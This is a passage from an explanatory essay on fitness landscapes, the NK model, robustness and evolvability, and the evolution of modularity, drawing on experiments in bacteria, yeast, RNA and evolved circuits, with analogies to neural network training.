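Modular epistasis might explain some results that appear to show global epistasis. Rojas Echenique and colleagues point out that a strain may enter an experiment with one main defect, and that most of its early improvements may be different ways to correct it. Once one mutation has corrected the defect, the others would add little benefit, even if the rest of the organism remained as easy to improve as before.

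Comparisons between distantly related strains also give mixed results. Johnson and colleagues describe work with four *E. coli* strains, the two most distant of which shared only 57% of their genes. Within each strain, fitter versions adapted more slowly, but fitness didn't predict which strain would adapt faster. Another study, of different strains, found that the less fit ones gained more. Overall fitness therefore helps predict how fast close relatives will adapt, but it is unreliable for systems built differently.

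### Counting peaks with the NK model

Diminishing returns make helpful steps smaller, but a population on a local peak has no helpful step at all. Stuart Kauffman's NK model is a simple illustration of how interactions create such peaks. A genotype has N sites, each in one of two states. Each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. For each site, the model draws a random contribution for every combination of these states. A genotype's fitness is the average of its sites' contributions.

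When K is zero, the sites don't interact, so there is only one peak. When K is N − 1, every site affects every other, so a single mutation replaces all the contributions with new random numbers. A genotype's fitness then provides no information about the fitness of its neighbours.

The expected number of peaks in this extreme case follows from a short argument. A genotype with N sites has N neighbours, and it is a peak if it is the fittest of that group of N + 1. All members of the group are equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, which gives

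$$\text{expected number of peaks} = \frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

With N = 10, there is one peak at K = 0 and about 93 are expected at K = 9.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use this formula to settle a dispute between Wright and Fisher. Wright feared that populations would get stuck on one of a landscape's many peaks. Fisher replied that peaks should be rare in many dimensions, because a peak has to be better than its surroundings in every dimension. Both are right about the random landscape. With 100 sites, only one genotype in 101 is a peak, but there are still more than 10^28 peaks.

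### Open paths that are too long

A population can also fail to reach a peak without being trapped, if the uphill path is extremely long. In a small example with three sites, each 0 or 1, fitness rises along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and the three remaining genotypes are less fit than 000. The only peak, 110, is two mutations from 000, but both direct routes pass through a less fit genotype. The population therefore has to take four steps, gaining a mutation at the third site and later losing it.

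Such detours can grow exponentially with the number of sites. If the climb doubled in length with every two sites added, a landscape with 100 sites could require about 10^15 steps. The essay *The computational complexity of progress* likens such a landscape to a maze rather than a mountain.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that the NK model can produce landscapes of this kind when each site interacts with only two others. From some starting genotypes on these landscapes, every uphill path takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of sites. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption.

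Kaznatcheev's broader claim covers any way of searching, including evolution that sometimes accepts harmful mutations. He proved that finding any peak of an NK landscape with K of 2 or more is as hard as the hardest problems in PLS (polynomial local search), a class of problems where the goal is a solution that no small change can improve. A method that could find a peak in polynomial time on every such landscape would therefore make every problem in PLS solvable in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

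The broader claim depends on the assumption that no such method exists, which computer scientists write as FP ≠ PLS. Most researchers think the assumption is probably true, according to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026). Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A faster-than-expected algorithm for hard logic problems would refute the assumption only if it ran in polynomial time. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* shows that even if the assumption were false, methods limited to uphill steps could still take too long, including on some landscapes with a single peak and a short path to it from every starting point.

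Long paths could also explain why improvement continues in an unchanging environment. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a proposal that populations on hard landscapes can keep adapting without ever reaching a peak, even though the number of genotypes is finite. The continuing gains in Lenski's experiment are consistent with this proposal, but also with a smooth landscape that has a distant optimum. Kaznatcheev's proof shows that some landscapes are hard, but not how often they occur in nature. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues also found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that adaptation time can grow exponentially with the length of a genetic sequence, even when selection guides adaptation over a wide area.

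### A landscape with many peaks that is easy to climb

Biologists can now measure fitness landscapes large enough to test some of these ideas. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied *folA*, a gene for an enzyme that *E. coli* needs for its metabolism and that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They varied nine positions in the gene's DNA, each of which can hold any of four chemical letters, giving 4^9 = 262,144 versions. They grew the versions together with the antibiotic and used DNA sequencing to see which became more common. This gave a fitness estimate for 99.7% of them.

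About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that didn't work. Papkou and colleagues analysed the working variants and their immediate neighbours, which formed a connected landscape of about 135,000 genotypes. The landscape had 514 peaks, but only 74 of them (14%) had high fitness. Reciprocal sign epistasis occurred in 12.5% of pairs of mutations.

When Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations from random starting points, 76.5% reached a high peak, after an average of 5.6 mutations. In a more realistic simulation with competing lineages and occasional harmful steps, 73% did. From Wright's argument, we would expect most populations to get stuck on the low peaks.

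The high peaks were easy to reach because uphill paths led to them from most of the landscape. A typical high peak was accessible from 69% of all genotypes, and a typical low peak from only 28 genotypes. Epistasis blocked many routes. Five mutations away from a high peak, only 21% of the shortest paths went uphill at every step. But five mutations can occur in up to 120 orders, so about 25 paths could remain open. Reciprocal sign epistasis between some pairs of mutations matters less when a population can acquire the same mutations in another order.

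The result is less surprising than it first appeared, because the *folA* landscape is far smoother than a random one. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, obtained almost the same figure for *folA* but pointed out an error in Papkou and colleagues' claim that the landscape had about as many peaks as a completely random one. The number of peaks rose to about 5,900 when Li and Zhang shuffled all the fitness values at random, and to about 1,500 when they shuffled only those of the working variants, which is arguably a fairer comparison.

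Not every landscape is as easy to climb. Li and Zhang simulated populations on six measured landscapes, covering various genes, proteins and measures of performance. The share of populations that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%, and landscapes with relatively fewer peaks were generally easier. Even on completely random landscapes, about a quarter of populations reached the top 14%, because higher peaks tend to be accessible from more places. Measurement error can create false peaks, so the real landscapes may be somewhat easier to climb than these figures suggest.

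Progress that seems blocked under one measure of performance may be possible under another. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the original coronavirus spike protein from the Omicron BA.1 version. None of the roughly 1.3 trillion orders in which these mutations could occur improved the protein's binding to human cells at every step, yet the virus evolved all 15. The researchers' explanation was that Omicron succeeded by evading the immune system, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness. Similarly, a developer who accepts only changes that raise one test score could reject steps that would improve a model in other ways.

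The number of peaks doesn't fully predict how easy it is to climb to high fitness either. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, simulated genotypes that affected fitness through 8 to 64 layers of simple switches. Some wide genotype-to-fitness maps with few layers had few peaks, yet uphill paths seldom connected low fitness to high fitness. Wide maps with many layers could have more peaks and still be easy to climb. However, the searches allowed only 8 to 32 sites to change, a tiny part of each genotype.

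All these experiments and simulations cover far fewer dimensions than a whole organism or a large neural network has. Li and Zhang note that peaks inaccessible when few sites can change often become accessible in landscapes with very many dimensions.

### Why large networks rarely get stuck in bad minima

In network training, the counterpart of a low peak is a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is high but every small change to the weights raises it. At a local minimum, the loss can't curve downward in any direction. At a saddle point, the slope is also zero, but the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so training can continue downhill.

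Fisher's reply to Wright suggests that saddle points should vastly outnumber minima in a large network. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, a flat point in ten dimensions would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a minimum. In 100 dimensions, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^30.

This argument isn't enough on its own, because directions in a real network aren't independent, and even a tiny share of an enormous number of points can be many points. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* concludes that a population on a random landscape with many more saddles than peaks would still probably end on a local peak instead of the highest one. Training works well only if the minima it reaches are nearly as good as the best one.

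LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reported in 2015 that large networks nearly always reached solutions of similar quality, whatever weights they started with. Many of a network's minima are also equivalent, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 equivalent ways, and it makes no difference which one training finds.

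Extra weights also give a network more ways to keep improving, because many different combinations of weights may fit the training data equally well. If changing one group of weights can't reduce the loss, changing another still might. Small networks have fewer alternatives, so they get stuck more easily.

Saddles can still slow training, because the slope near them is very shallow. Suppose each training step increases a network's distance from a saddle by 1% along the downhill direction. A network that starts a millionth of a unit away then needs about 1,400 steps to move one unit away. Random errors in the gradient can shorten the delay by pushing the weights further from the saddle. Until the network escapes, its loss barely changes, so a developer could easily mistake the saddle for a minimum and stop training too soon.

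## Does resistance to damage help or hinder later change?

Organisms tolerate many mutations and have still evolved. Biologists call this the paradox of robustness and evolvability. Selection needs differences to act on, so a system that mutations don't alter seems unable to evolve. The usual answer is that a mutation with no visible effect can still change what the next mutation does.

### Many sequences, one structure

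Much of the evidence comes from RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of chemical letter that folds back on itself as some letters pair with others. Biologists treat the sequence of letters as the genotype and the pattern of pairs as the phenotype, partly because a computer can quickly predict the pattern from the sequence. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible sequences of 12 letters fold into only 57 structures. Sequences are spread very unevenly among structures, and of those with 20 letters, 95% fold into just 10% of the structures.

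Andreas Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, argued that the paradox disappears once biologists measure a single sequence and a whole structure separately. (This is a different Wagner from the co-author of Wagner and Altenberg.)

| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence | Share of its neighbours with the same structure | Number of other structures among its neighbours |
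| One structure | Average of that share over all its sequences | Number of other structures next to any of its sequences |

More robust sequences had fewer new structures next to them (a correlation of −0.64 across 75,000 sequences of 30 letters), but more robust structures had more new structures next to them (0.55 across 25,000 structures).

### A neutral network worked by hand

Both results can hold even with eight genotypes, each with three sites that can be 0 or 1. Let 000, 001, 011 and 111 all produce phenotype A. Let 010 produce B, 100 produce C, 101 produce D and 110 produce E. The four genotypes of A form a neutral network:

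| Genotype | Neighbours that also produce A | New phenotypes one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 of 3 | B, C |
| 001 | 2 of 3 | D |
| 011 | 2 of 3 | B |
| 111 | 1 of 3 | D, E |

Within phenotype A, the more robust genotypes are next to fewer new phenotypes, but A's genotypes together are next to all four other phenotypes. Each of those four has a single genotype, no robustness, and only two or three phenotypes next to it.

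Suppose the environment changes so that E is the best phenotype and B, C and D are lethal. As in the earlier three-site example, the only path from 000 to 110 goes through 001, 011 and 111, but here a lineage has to drift along it, because only the last step raises fitness. If mutations hit the three sites at random and the lineage keeps every harmless one, reaching E takes 30 mutations on average. Even from 111, it would take 12 on average, because the lineage may drift back before it reaches E. If 001, 011 and 111 were lethal instead of producing A, the lineage would never reach E.

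### How well the RNA evidence supports this

In Wagner's sample, the number of sequences per structure varied by a factor of 1,600, but the robustness of sequences varied only by a factor of 37. A robust structure therefore has a few fewer new neighbours at each sequence but gains far more from having so many sequences. Sequences with the same structure also have different neighbours. When Wagner sampled 100 such sequences, the number of distinct structures next to them was typically 60% of what it would have been with no overlap, compared with 1% if all the neighbourhoods had been identical.

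The correlation of 0.55 partly reflects how Wagner measured evolvability. Neutral networks are too large to search completely, so Wagner multiplied the number of new structures found in a sample by how common the original structure was. Common structures tend to be more robust, so this multiplication helps produce a positive correlation.

Simulated populations provide more direct evidence. Wagner let populations of 500 sequences mutate for ten generations and removed every sequence that lost its original structure. Populations with a common, robust structure then had an average of 2,118 different structures one mutation away, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile structure. The robust populations lost fewer members to mutations, so they spread further across the network. The same pattern appeared more weakly across 4,000 structures (a correlation of 0.27).

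Wagner used random sequences, which might have differed from those in organisms. But Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008) found in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* that the neutral networks of natural RNA molecules aren't unusually small.

A wider choice of structures doesn't necessarily make a particular one easier to find. Wagner also chose target structures in advance and counted the random mutations needed to reach them, rejecting any mutation that led further away. The robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to the count, because a typical search passed through 63 other structures and the starting point soon stopped mattering. Wagner's result therefore supports the claim that robustness increases variation, but not that it increases the share of useful changes.

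### When robustness slows adaptation

Too much robustness must eventually prevent change, since a population in which every mutation is neutral never produces anything new. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, modelled how much robustness helps adaptation and how much hinders it. In their model, a fraction q of mutations are neutral. The others lead to one of K phenotypes within reach of the genotype, out of P phenotypes in total. Each neutral mutation produces a genotype with a new set of K phenotypes within reach.

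Suppose a lineage needs one particular phenotype and doesn't yet have it within reach. The chance that its next mutation is neutral and brings the phenotype within reach is qK/P. The chance that the following mutation then produces it is (1 − q)/K. The chance of both is

$$\frac{qK}{P}\times\frac{1-q}{K}=\frac{q(1-q)}{P}$$

This is zero when no mutations are neutral and when all of them are, and it is highest when half are. Draghi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the full model, which allows for longer waits and many competing individuals, though the best level there isn't always one half. The best level of robustness was higher when each genotype could reach a smaller share of all phenotypes. If every phenotype is already within reach (K = P), neutral mutations give access to no new ones, and robustness only causes delay.

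RNA meets the condition under which robustness helps adaptation. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a 40-letter sequence can reach about 19 of more than 60,000 structures by mutation, and that a neutral mutation replaces about 30% of those it can reach. Robustness sped up adaptation less in larger populations and at higher mutation rates, probably because such populations already contain plenty of variety.

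*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) reports laboratory evidence that robustness made it easier for a virus to evolve resistance to heat. However, the experiment compared strains of high and low robustness, and Draghi and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show whether adaptation is easiest at an intermediate level.

### Which genotypes are neighbours

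Neutral networks exist only because genotypes with the same phenotype tend to be close together. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a word game that the biologist John Maynard Smith used in 1970. The player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Only 0.9% of four-letter strings are English words, and each string has 100 neighbours one letter away, so words scattered at random would have fewer than one neighbouring word on average. Real words have about 11, because English spelling follows patterns, such as a vowel in second place.

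The effect is much larger in RNA. Among sequences of 55 letters, an average structure accounts for about one sequence in 10 trillion, but about 14% of a typical sequence's neighbours share its structure. A sequence needs roughly one such neighbour out of 165 (0.6%) for large networks to form, so clustering makes these networks possible.

Clustering also makes new structures harder to find. Greenbury and colleagues found that neighbouring sequences on a neutral network tend to have similar structures around them, so a short drift reaches fewer new ones. New structures also occur in clumps. In one comparison, 12% of the sequences with one structure had a neighbour with a second structure, while the second structure's overall frequency implied 20%. But sequences that fold properly had fewer neighbours that failed to fold, which makes exploration safer.

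Some mutations are also more likely than others, and the more likely ones tend to be harmless. In real genomes, swaps between chemically similar letters occur more often than other swaps. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* (Partha and Raman, 2014) included a realistic bias of this kind, which raised the average robustness of structures from 0.32 to 0.39 and lowered their evolvability by a tenth. The correlation between the two fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Treating all mutations as equally likely therefore overstates how much robustness helps evolvability, though the benefit remains.

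How far the result extends beyond molecules is less clear. Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, proved that more robust phenotypes are expected to be more evolvable even when genotypes map to phenotypes at random. But Syrowatka, in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, concluded from two other mathematical models that the relationship depends on the mechanisms that shape how genotypes map to phenotypes.

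Whether robustness helps or hinders later change may depend on the kind of spare capacity a system has. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, distinguishes identical spares from parts whose functions only partly overlap. An example of partial overlap is the two chemical pathways by which cells can break down glucose, which can stand in for each other but yield different products. In simulations Whitacre describes, systems with identical spares were robust but could reach few new phenotypes, while systems with partly overlapping parts were both robust and evolvable. Whitacre suggests that this is why engineered systems, which usually rely on identical spares, often become harder to adapt as designers make them more robust.

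### Does adaptation make a system more robust?

Selection can favour robustness when mutations are frequent. Suppose one type of organism averages 1.5 offspring and 80% of its mutations are lethal, while another averages 1.2 offspring and 20% of its mutations are lethal. If a tenth of offspring carry a mutation, the first type averages 1.38 survivors and the second 1.18. If half do, the first averages 0.90 and the second 1.08. The second type leaves more survivors once more than about 31% of offspring carry a mutation. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the favoured type occupies a lower but flatter part of the fitness landscape.

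When mutations are rare, adaptation can leave a population less robust to them. In *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, Johnson, Desai and Cooper (2022) put each of 91 gene-disrupting mutations into 144 clones, taken from 12 yeast populations at six points over 8,000 to 10,000 generations. Half the populations had evolved in a rich medium at 30°C and half in a different medium at 37°C. Fitness rose in both conditions, but the mutations became more damaging on average only in the rich medium, where the trend was clear in four of the six populations when each was analyzed separately.

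The difference came from the balance between mutations with opposite trends. In the rich medium, 33 of 77 mutations had worse effects in fitter yeast and 9 had better ones. At 37°C, 17 of 74 had worse effects and 13 had better ones. A clone's fitness explained only about 18% of the variation in a typical mutation's effect. A model that allowed for sudden changes in particular populations explained 54% in the rich medium and 41% at 37°C. So the loss of robustness seems to depend on which mutations a population acquired, not just on how well adapted it became. The true decline in the rich medium may be larger, because the most harmful mutations were hardest to measure in the fittest clones.

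By contrast, neural networks that copied themselves became more robust as they evolved. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network inherited a string of 100 bits that specified its layers and training settings, then learned both to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and copying errors became mutations. Over time fewer mutations were lethal, and average robustness rose along with average fitness.

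The contrast with yeast has at least two likely causes. These networks mutated far more often than microbes do, which makes flat regions more valuable. Shvartzman and Ram also counted the survival of offspring as part of fitness, so a fall in lethal mutations raised fitness and robustness together. The networks inherited only their design and learned their weights afresh in each generation, so the code for the design became robust, and the result provides little evidence about the flatness of a trained network's weights.

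Noise can favour flat regions among weights too. If a network is at a minimum and each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the loss rises on average by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_i$$

where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along weight i. Suppose a narrow minimum has a loss of 1.00 and a total curvature of 100, while a wide one has a loss of 1.05 and a total curvature of 10. The wide one has the lower average loss once σ exceeds about 0.033. Noise from gradient descent isn't equal in every direction, so this is only a rough guide to where training ends up. Sharpness may also affect how much language models forget during fine-tuning.

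### Protection that lets parts decay

Robustness can also make a system harder to simplify. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, uses "paradox of robustness" for a different problem from Wagner's. In Frank's sense, the better a system protects itself against the failure of its parts, the less its parts need to stay reliable.

Suppose one check in the body misses 1% of the cells that could become cancerous. If a second, independent check also misses 1%, only one cell in 10,000 gets past both. A mutation that doubles the first check's failure rate now lets through one extra cell in 10,000 instead of one in 100, so selection against it is about 100 times weaker. Over many generations, the first check might decay until it misses 20%. The two together would still miss only 0.2%, which is better than the original 1%. But an organism that then lost the second check would miss 20%, so the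 added protection has become almost impossible to remove.

Frank acknowledges that convincing biological examples are hard to find, because biologists would have to trace both the origin of the protection and the later decay. The clearest case comes from computing, where engineers once relied on expensive, dependable hard drives. Later they spread partly duplicated data across many drives so that no data was lost if one failed, which let them use cheaper drives that failed more often. Unlike evolution, engineers can discard such a design and start again.

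A mechanism that protects against damage can both help and restrict later adaptation. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, which makes some otherwise damaging mutations harmless and lets them accumulate as variation that later adaptation can use. But an organism that has accumulated them can no longer easily do without Hsp90.

Frank suggests that repeated rounds of protection and decay could explain why gene regulation has so many layers and connections, and compares it to deep neural networks. Many of these networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data, yet they often do well on new data. Frank reasons that if dense wiring helps systems learn, it may also have helped organisms adapt. This is speculation, and developers choose a network's layers before training, whereas in Frank's account the layers of gene regulation build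 up because evolution can't remove them. A closer parallel might be a developer who adds a filter to catch a model's bad outputs, pays less attention to the model's own errors, and later can't safely remove the filter.

### Connected solutions in trained networks

Trained neural networks have something similar to neutral networks. In 2018 two research groups found that they could connect separately trained networks by curved paths through weight space where the loss stayed low. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution. The straight line between the same networks usually crossed a region of high loss.

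A network with two weights shows why the path has to curve. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output equals the input. Any weights with ab = 1 give the correct output, including (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4). Halfway along the straight line between those two points, the weights are (2.125, 2.125) and the output is about 4.5 times the correct value. Along the curve ab = 1, the error stays at zero all the way from one point to the other.

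Robustness varies along this curve, as it does along a neutral network. If the loss is (ab − 1)², the total curvature is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 0.25). The networks at these two points behave identically, but small random noise in a and b increases the loss about eight times as much at the second point.

Extra weights can connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. The weights (−1, −1) also give zero error, but no error-free path leads there from (1, 1), because a would have to pass through zero. A second pair of weights, whose output is added to that of the first, makes such a path possible. The second pair can gradually grow to produce the whole output while the first shrinks to zero. The first pair can then grow back with negative weights as the second shrinks, and the total output stays correct throughout.

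The comparison with neutral networks fails in several respects. All genotypes on a neutral network have the same phenotype, but two neural networks with equally low loss can make different mistakes. Training also won't necessarily follow a low-loss path. Researchers find these paths by searching for them, and where the loss is perfectly flat, the gradient is zero, so only noise moves the weights. Drift matters less when a developer has a gradient for the new task, because the network doesn't have to find the right change by chance.

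A low loss along the whole path also doesn't mean that new abilities are easier to reach from some points than from others, which is the part of Wagner's argument that matters for evolvability. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning models from many points along one path on the same new task, with the same amount of training, and comparing how much each one improved.

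## Do modularity and the capacity to adapt arise on their own?

Modularity limits the damage that one change can do to the rest of a system. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that simulated evolution towards a fixed goal almost always produces non-modular designs, and that it erodes modularity even when the experimenters supply it at the start. Organisms nevertheless have many modules, such as limbs, organs and signalling pathways inside cells, so some other condition must favour them.

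### Why a fixed goal produces tangled designs

Tangled designs have two advantages over modular ones when selection rewards only present fitness. There are far more of them, so blind search is more likely to find one, and they are often slightly more efficient. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates, simple components that together can compute any logical function. In one task, the circuit received two pairs of inputs and had to report whether each pair had exactly one input on. An engineer would probably build one module for each pair and a third to combine their answers, which takes 11 gates. Evolution typically found a tangled circuit with 10.

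A circuit that starts out modular loses its modules in a similar way, because there are many ways to connect two modules and at least one almost always raises fitness.

Kashtan and colleagues explain both results with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In a reduced version, a system computes an output ax + by from two inputs, x and y, where a and b are the strengths of its connections. The system is modular if the output depends only on x, so that b = 0. Suppose the output should be 1 when both inputs are 1. Fitness is then

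$$F = -(a+b-1)^2 - \varepsilon\,(a^2+b^2)$$

where the first term penalises errors and the second is a small cost for strong connections. Any a and b that add up to 1 give the correct output. The modular solution (1, 0) costs ε, but the even split (½, ½) costs only half as much, so selection favours the split.

If a and b move up the slope of F, the error shrinks quickly and the cost shrinks slowly. With ε = 0.01, the output is almost correct after about one unit of time, but the connections take about 230 units to get 99% of the way to the even split. A system that starts at (1, 0) reaches about (0.75, 0.25) after 35 units. The same equations describe a tiny neural network trained by gradient descent with weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. A gradient therefore doesn't produce modules by itself.

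### Goals that change but share parts

Kashtan and Alon evolved modular circuits by switching between two goals every 20 generations. One goal was to report whether both pairs of inputs met a condition, and the other was to report whether either pair did. If a circuit has a separate module for each pair, only the part that combines the modules' outputs has to be rewired when the goal changes. The evolved circuits typically had this structure, with 11 gates. Kashtan and Alon called such goals "modularly varying" because they combine the same subproblems in different ways.

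The two-connection model shows why this works. Add a second goal, in which the output should be 1 when x = 1 and y = −1. The cheapest solution to this goal alone is (½, −½), which isn't modular either, but only (1, 0) solves both goals. If the environment switches rapidly and spends half its time on each, the average fitness is

$$\bar F = -(a-1)^2 - b^2 - \varepsilon\,(a^2+b^2)$$

Errors now push a towards 1 and b towards 0. With ε = 0.01, the connections get 99% of the way to their final values in 2.3 units of time instead of 230. The benefit disappears if the goals change too slowly, and the modular structure decays if they stop changing.

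This hundredfold speedup exaggerates the practical benefit, because the output was already nearly correct after one unit under the fixed goal. Simulations of circuits are better evidence, because their measure was the number of generations until a circuit solved its task perfectly. Varying the goal reduced this number, especially for difficult tasks. If one task took ten times as long as another under a fixed goal, its speedup was about five times as large.

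The goals have to be related. In larger versions of the model, two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common, so the system moves back and forth between them and does badly at both.

Goals can also differ between places instead of changing over time. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) gave four neighbouring populations of circuits different goals built from the same subproblems. They scored modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Tangled circuits score near 0 and modular ones above 0.3. The average score was 0.16 when every population survived, and 0.40 when one population died out every 100 generations and migrants from its neighbours replaced it. Extinctions made no difference when all four populations had the same goal.

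The modular circuits had one more gate on average, which lowered their fitness slightly. They spread because they could adapt quickly to an empty site, mainly by combining modules from different neighbours. In surviving lineages, 87% of successful migrations were to a site that had just become empty, compared with 22% expected by chance. These lineages therefore faced changing goals, even though the goal at each site stayed the same.

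Varying goals don't always produce modules. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that the effect appears only at some rates of change and is absent in some types of network. In simulations from *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, gene networks with alternating targets became able to produce new phenotypes but did not become more modular under any of the settings tested. So modularity isn't the only way for a system to become adaptable. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in the way these experiments require.

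### A cost on connections

Modules can evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalizes each connection. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks that received patterns from an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network had to indicate whether both the left and right halves contained a pattern that counted as an object. It had up to three hidden layers, with at most 8, 4 and 2 nodes. Mutations could add or remove connections and change their strengths, but no gradient guided these changes.

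Clune and colleagues ran 50 populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations with selection for performance alone. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more. They then moved networks that performed the first task perfectly to a new one, detecting whether either half contained an object, and repeated the experiment with the tasks in the opposite order.

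| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs needed to obtain 50 perfect networks on the first task | 320 | 110 |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

These modularity scores aren't comparable with those for the circuits, which used a different scale.

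The penalty in the two-connection model favoured a tangled solution because it depended on the strength of connections. Clune and colleagues penalised each connection equally, regardless of its strength. Under that rule, (1, 0) has a lower penalty than (½, ½) because it uses one connection instead of two. But (0, 1) has the same penalty as (1, 0) and connects the output to the wrong input, so having few connections doesn't guarantee useful modules. The penalty also made networks somewhat more modular when the task had no natural parts and required information from all eight pixels at once.

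Both groups started the transfer test with perfect scores on the old task, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, the networks that evolved with a connection cost were smaller, so they may have adapted faster partly because they had less to adjust. The new task used the same subproblems as the old one, so the result doesn't show that these networks would adapt faster to an unrelated task.

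*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes the experiment as a very general but highly abstract model that doesn't represent any real animal. The evidence that organisms minimise their connections is strongest for brains and blood vessels, and weaker for networks of genes, where a connection has no physical length. Neural network developers can apply a similar pressure directly by adding a penalty during training. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024) did this after finding that pretrained models didn't divide well into clusters.

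### Can selection favour adaptability itself?

Many biologists have doubted that selection could favour evolvability, the capacity to adapt, because selection favours traits for their present effects and the benefits of evolvability come later. It might if lineages compete over long periods, because those that fail to adapt die out and leave room for others. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested this idea for three years with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*.

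The bacteria had to keep switching between two forms. One makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still liquid, where it can get oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each lineage had six days to evolve from the first form to the second, then three days to evolve back. The researchers spread a sample of each culture on a plate and used one colony of the required form to start the next culture. If they found no such colony, the lineage became extinct and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place.

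Barnett and colleagues set up four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the lineages that took over had lost a gene for repairing DNA, which raised their overall mutation rates about 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate didn't change, but the successful lineage evolved an extremely mutable site in one gene.

That gene produces a protein that breaks down the chemical signal for making cellulose. Disabling the gene therefore turns cellulose production on, and restoring it turns production off. The highly mutable site developed in several steps:

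1. Mutations in many different genes caused the early switches, but later ones increasingly involved this gene.
2. Some mutations damaged the gene or reduced its activity, and others compensated by making cells transcribe it more often (transcription copies a gene into RNA, the first step in making its protein). By the end of a series of 24 mutations, transcription was 30 times its original level.
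3. Frequent transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation, which made it more likely that a sequence of seven letters near the start of the gene would be duplicated. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters scramble the rest of the message and disable the gene.
4. Repeated sequences easily slip out of alignment when DNA is copied. Losing the extra copy restored the gene, as did gaining two more, because 21 extra letters are a multiple of three. More copies made further slips more likely.

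Before the successful lineage duplicated the sequence, these mutations occurred at three times the ancestor's rate. The rate rose to about 450 times the ancestor's with one extra copy and more than 10,000 times with five. Once lineages began to switch in this way, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

Each mutation had an immediate benefit because it gave the cells the form they needed at the time. This answers part of the usual objection to selection for evolvability, since a mutation that helps now doesn't have to survive on its future value alone. Different mutations that were equally useful at first left their lineages with different prospects, and competition between lineages could then act on that difference.

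In a harsher test, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those died out at the next switch. Lineages that gained copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

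The mutable site also had a wider benefit. During the six-day phase, 21% of switches at this site came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these additional mutations were useful, and two together raised the fitness of the cellulose-making form by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells which switch early have more time to adapt in other ways.

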